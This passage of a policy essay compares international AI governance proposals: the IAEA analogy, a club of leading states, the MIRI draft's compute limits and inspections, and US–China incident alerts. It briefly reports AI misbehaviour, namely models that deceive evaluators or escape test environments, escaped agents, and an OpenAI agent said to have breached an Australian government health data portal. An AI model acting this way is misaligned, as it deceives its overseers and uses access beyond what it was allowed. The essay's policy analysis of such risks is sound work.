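The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Horowitz and Kahn reject the idea. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient that others cannot obtain without them. They think AI has no such ingredient, so they expect export controls to delay the technology's spread but not stop it. They would rather rely on existing regulators and on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation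 Organization.

In June 2025, they considered it uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real danger or a hypothetical one, and they wrote that AI was "not a weapon at all". The events of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, make it harder to treat AI as an ordinary commercial technology. But those events don't refute their argument about control, since a dangerous technology can still be impossible to confine.

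Shared standards would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because a company that withholds a dangerous model could still complain that its rivals were not doing the same. An airline that follows common safety rules gets access to foreign airports, but withholding a dangerous model mostly protects other people.

Scher and colleagues defend a limited use of the analogy. They borrow individual measures from older treaties, such as inventories of declared equipment, cameras and short-notice inspections. In their view, a precedent shows that governments can implement such a measure, but does not prove that it will work for AI.

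Some of the nuclear lessons are also worth keeping because they concern how governments behave. Argentina and Brazil were concerned with each other's duties, and Egypt was angry over broken promises. Neither reaction depended on how hard it is to make fissile material, and an AI agreement could easily provoke both.

The NPT's very high membership is a less reliable guide for AI. An AI agreement might lack inducements as strong as reactor sales and American military protection, and it would need the country with the best alternative to joining to join anyway.

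### How proposed agreements divide the duties

Proposals for AI range from strict limits on most of the world to little more than an exchange of information. Under one strict proposal, a club of leading states would restrain everyone else. The MIRI draft instead sets equal limits on training for all its members. Liu Chong, who directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, made a much looser proposal in September 2026. He wants the United States and China to start with shared terms for AI risks, as the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reported, citing the South China Morning Post.

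| Arrangement | Who bears the heavier burden | Who could block it | Compensation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club of leading states | Countries outside it | Members that make essential equipment | Chips and models for approved buyers | Mostly checks on buyers |
| MIRI draft | The United States gives up its lead, and most members have no vote | The United States or China | Permission to buy and use AI chips | Continuous monitoring and inspections |
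| Shared terms and incident reports | Probably American developers | Either government | Shared safety tools | Mostly each side's own reports |

### A club that limits everyone else

The January 2025 diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, was close to a club arrangement. Some of Amodei's proposals also resemble one. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that he has called for coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies. He also proposes the chip limits and worldwide safety testing described earlier.

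China cannot veto such a club, but its officials have already objected. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolize standards. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that month that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make cooperation on regulation harder, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Both statements serve China's interest in getting chips, so they are weak evidence of resentment.

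The club is weak in practice because it gives China no reason to restrain itself. Chinese developers could keep publishing the weights of powerful models for use by anyone the club was trying to limit, unless Beijing stopped them for its own reasons. The club could also fail from within if the Netherlands, for example, decided that ASML's sales mattered more than the restrictions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group faced a similar risk from its own members, but they did not have to worry that an outsider would give away finished fuel.

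### Equal limits on training

The MIRI draft would prohibit every member from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of oversight. The upper limit is very low by 2026 standards. By ChinaTalk's count, the largest Chinese model as of October had been trained with about 20 times that many operations, and China's draft export controls start at 100 times the limit.

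Equal limits would disadvantage the United States more than China, because they would freeze the competition while America was ahead and let China close much of the gap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead. Washington, as the leader, is therefore likely to object to restraining itself. Beijing isn't eager either, as Rao reported in September in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), although the most prominent calls had come from American executives and not from the US government.

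Other countries would face a different inequality. People could keep running models trained before the agreement, including those far above the limit, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent. The NPT's 1967 cutoff had a similar effect, although a newcomer to AI could still download an old open-weight model.

The draft also gives the United States and China much more power than other members. They would be the only initial members of the agreement's executive council, which could admit others later. Each could veto decisions by the technical body, and inspectors from both would have to approve any training between the two thresholds, wherever it took place. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which India or France could not do.

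The council could also tighten the limits without asking the other members. Brazil and Egypt could stay in the NPT without accepting the Additional Protocol, but the MIRI draft would not let members refuse stricter limits and stay, so a dissatisfied government might have to leave or never join. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang as wanting all countries to discuss AI rules within the United Nations framework. If China meant that, it would have to explain to developing countries why it had accepted one of only two seats on the council.

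In return, members could buy AI chips from each other and use them under supervision, while sellers would normally refuse non-member countries. Council members would pay for the technical body. The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence. Like the Montreal Protocol, it combines a reward for joining with a penalty for staying out. But the protocol's fund paid poorer countries to comply, whereas the draft's main reward is permission for members to keep using a technology they already have.

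Verification would be intensive. Members would have 120 days to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring. Military and intelligence sites could have lighter checks, with less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that this could damage the agreement if countries see it as unfair. The two council members probably have the most sites of this kind, so the lighter checks would help them most.

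### Shared terms and incident reports

Liu proposes much less. He suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy in an AI system, which kinds of behaviour count as security incidents, and when growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. He does not want them to adopt the same industrial policy or share their models' parameters. He would adjust the response as risks change instead of fixing red lines in advance, and he wants this minimal cooperation to continue even if the technological rivalry gets worse.

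Other Chinese scholars have made compatible suggestions. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes organizing the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. In an article for HK01, Li Yan, another CICIR researcher, suggests that the two powers notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios. She also wants them to help developing countries with computing power and training, partly because poorly governed places could endanger everyone. This help would compensate countries that a bilateral arrangement leaves out.

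China and the United States already share some vocabulary for AI risks. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that a Chinese standards committee's latest safety framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. American developers also worry about these risks. However, the framework is only guidance and gives no outside evaluator the right to stay in a laboratory during training.

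The US has also tried to keep its rivalry with China separate from safety cooperation. It left chip export controls out of its proposal for AI incident alerts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This makes the alert system easier to agree on, but China would get no relief from those controls in return for reporting incidents.

Even this arrangement would burden the two sides unequally. Liu argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their most advanced models are closed. They would probably also have more incidents to report, since they have the most capable systems. A warning about an escaped agent could reveal what the agent was able to do. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.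 In return, Liu proposes only that mature safety tools become a public good that any country can use.

Triolo also thinks both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might not know about an accident in time to warn anyone. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the private sector's absence as a weakness of the plan. A bilateral channel would also leave out other countries that an accident might affect. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

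Either government could stop reporting at any time, and the other might not notice. The arrangement would also not prevent anyone from training, stealing or publishing a dangerous model, so it would do little by itself to secure sensitive capabilities. It would mainly help with the assurance problem, because two governments cannot check whether they are keeping the same limit until they agree on what it means.

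Deciding when to stop training is the part of Liu's proposal most likely to cause trouble. If both governments agreed on a level of risk at which developers must pause, the same rule would apply to everyone, but the first company to reach that level, probably an American one for now, would have to stop before the others.
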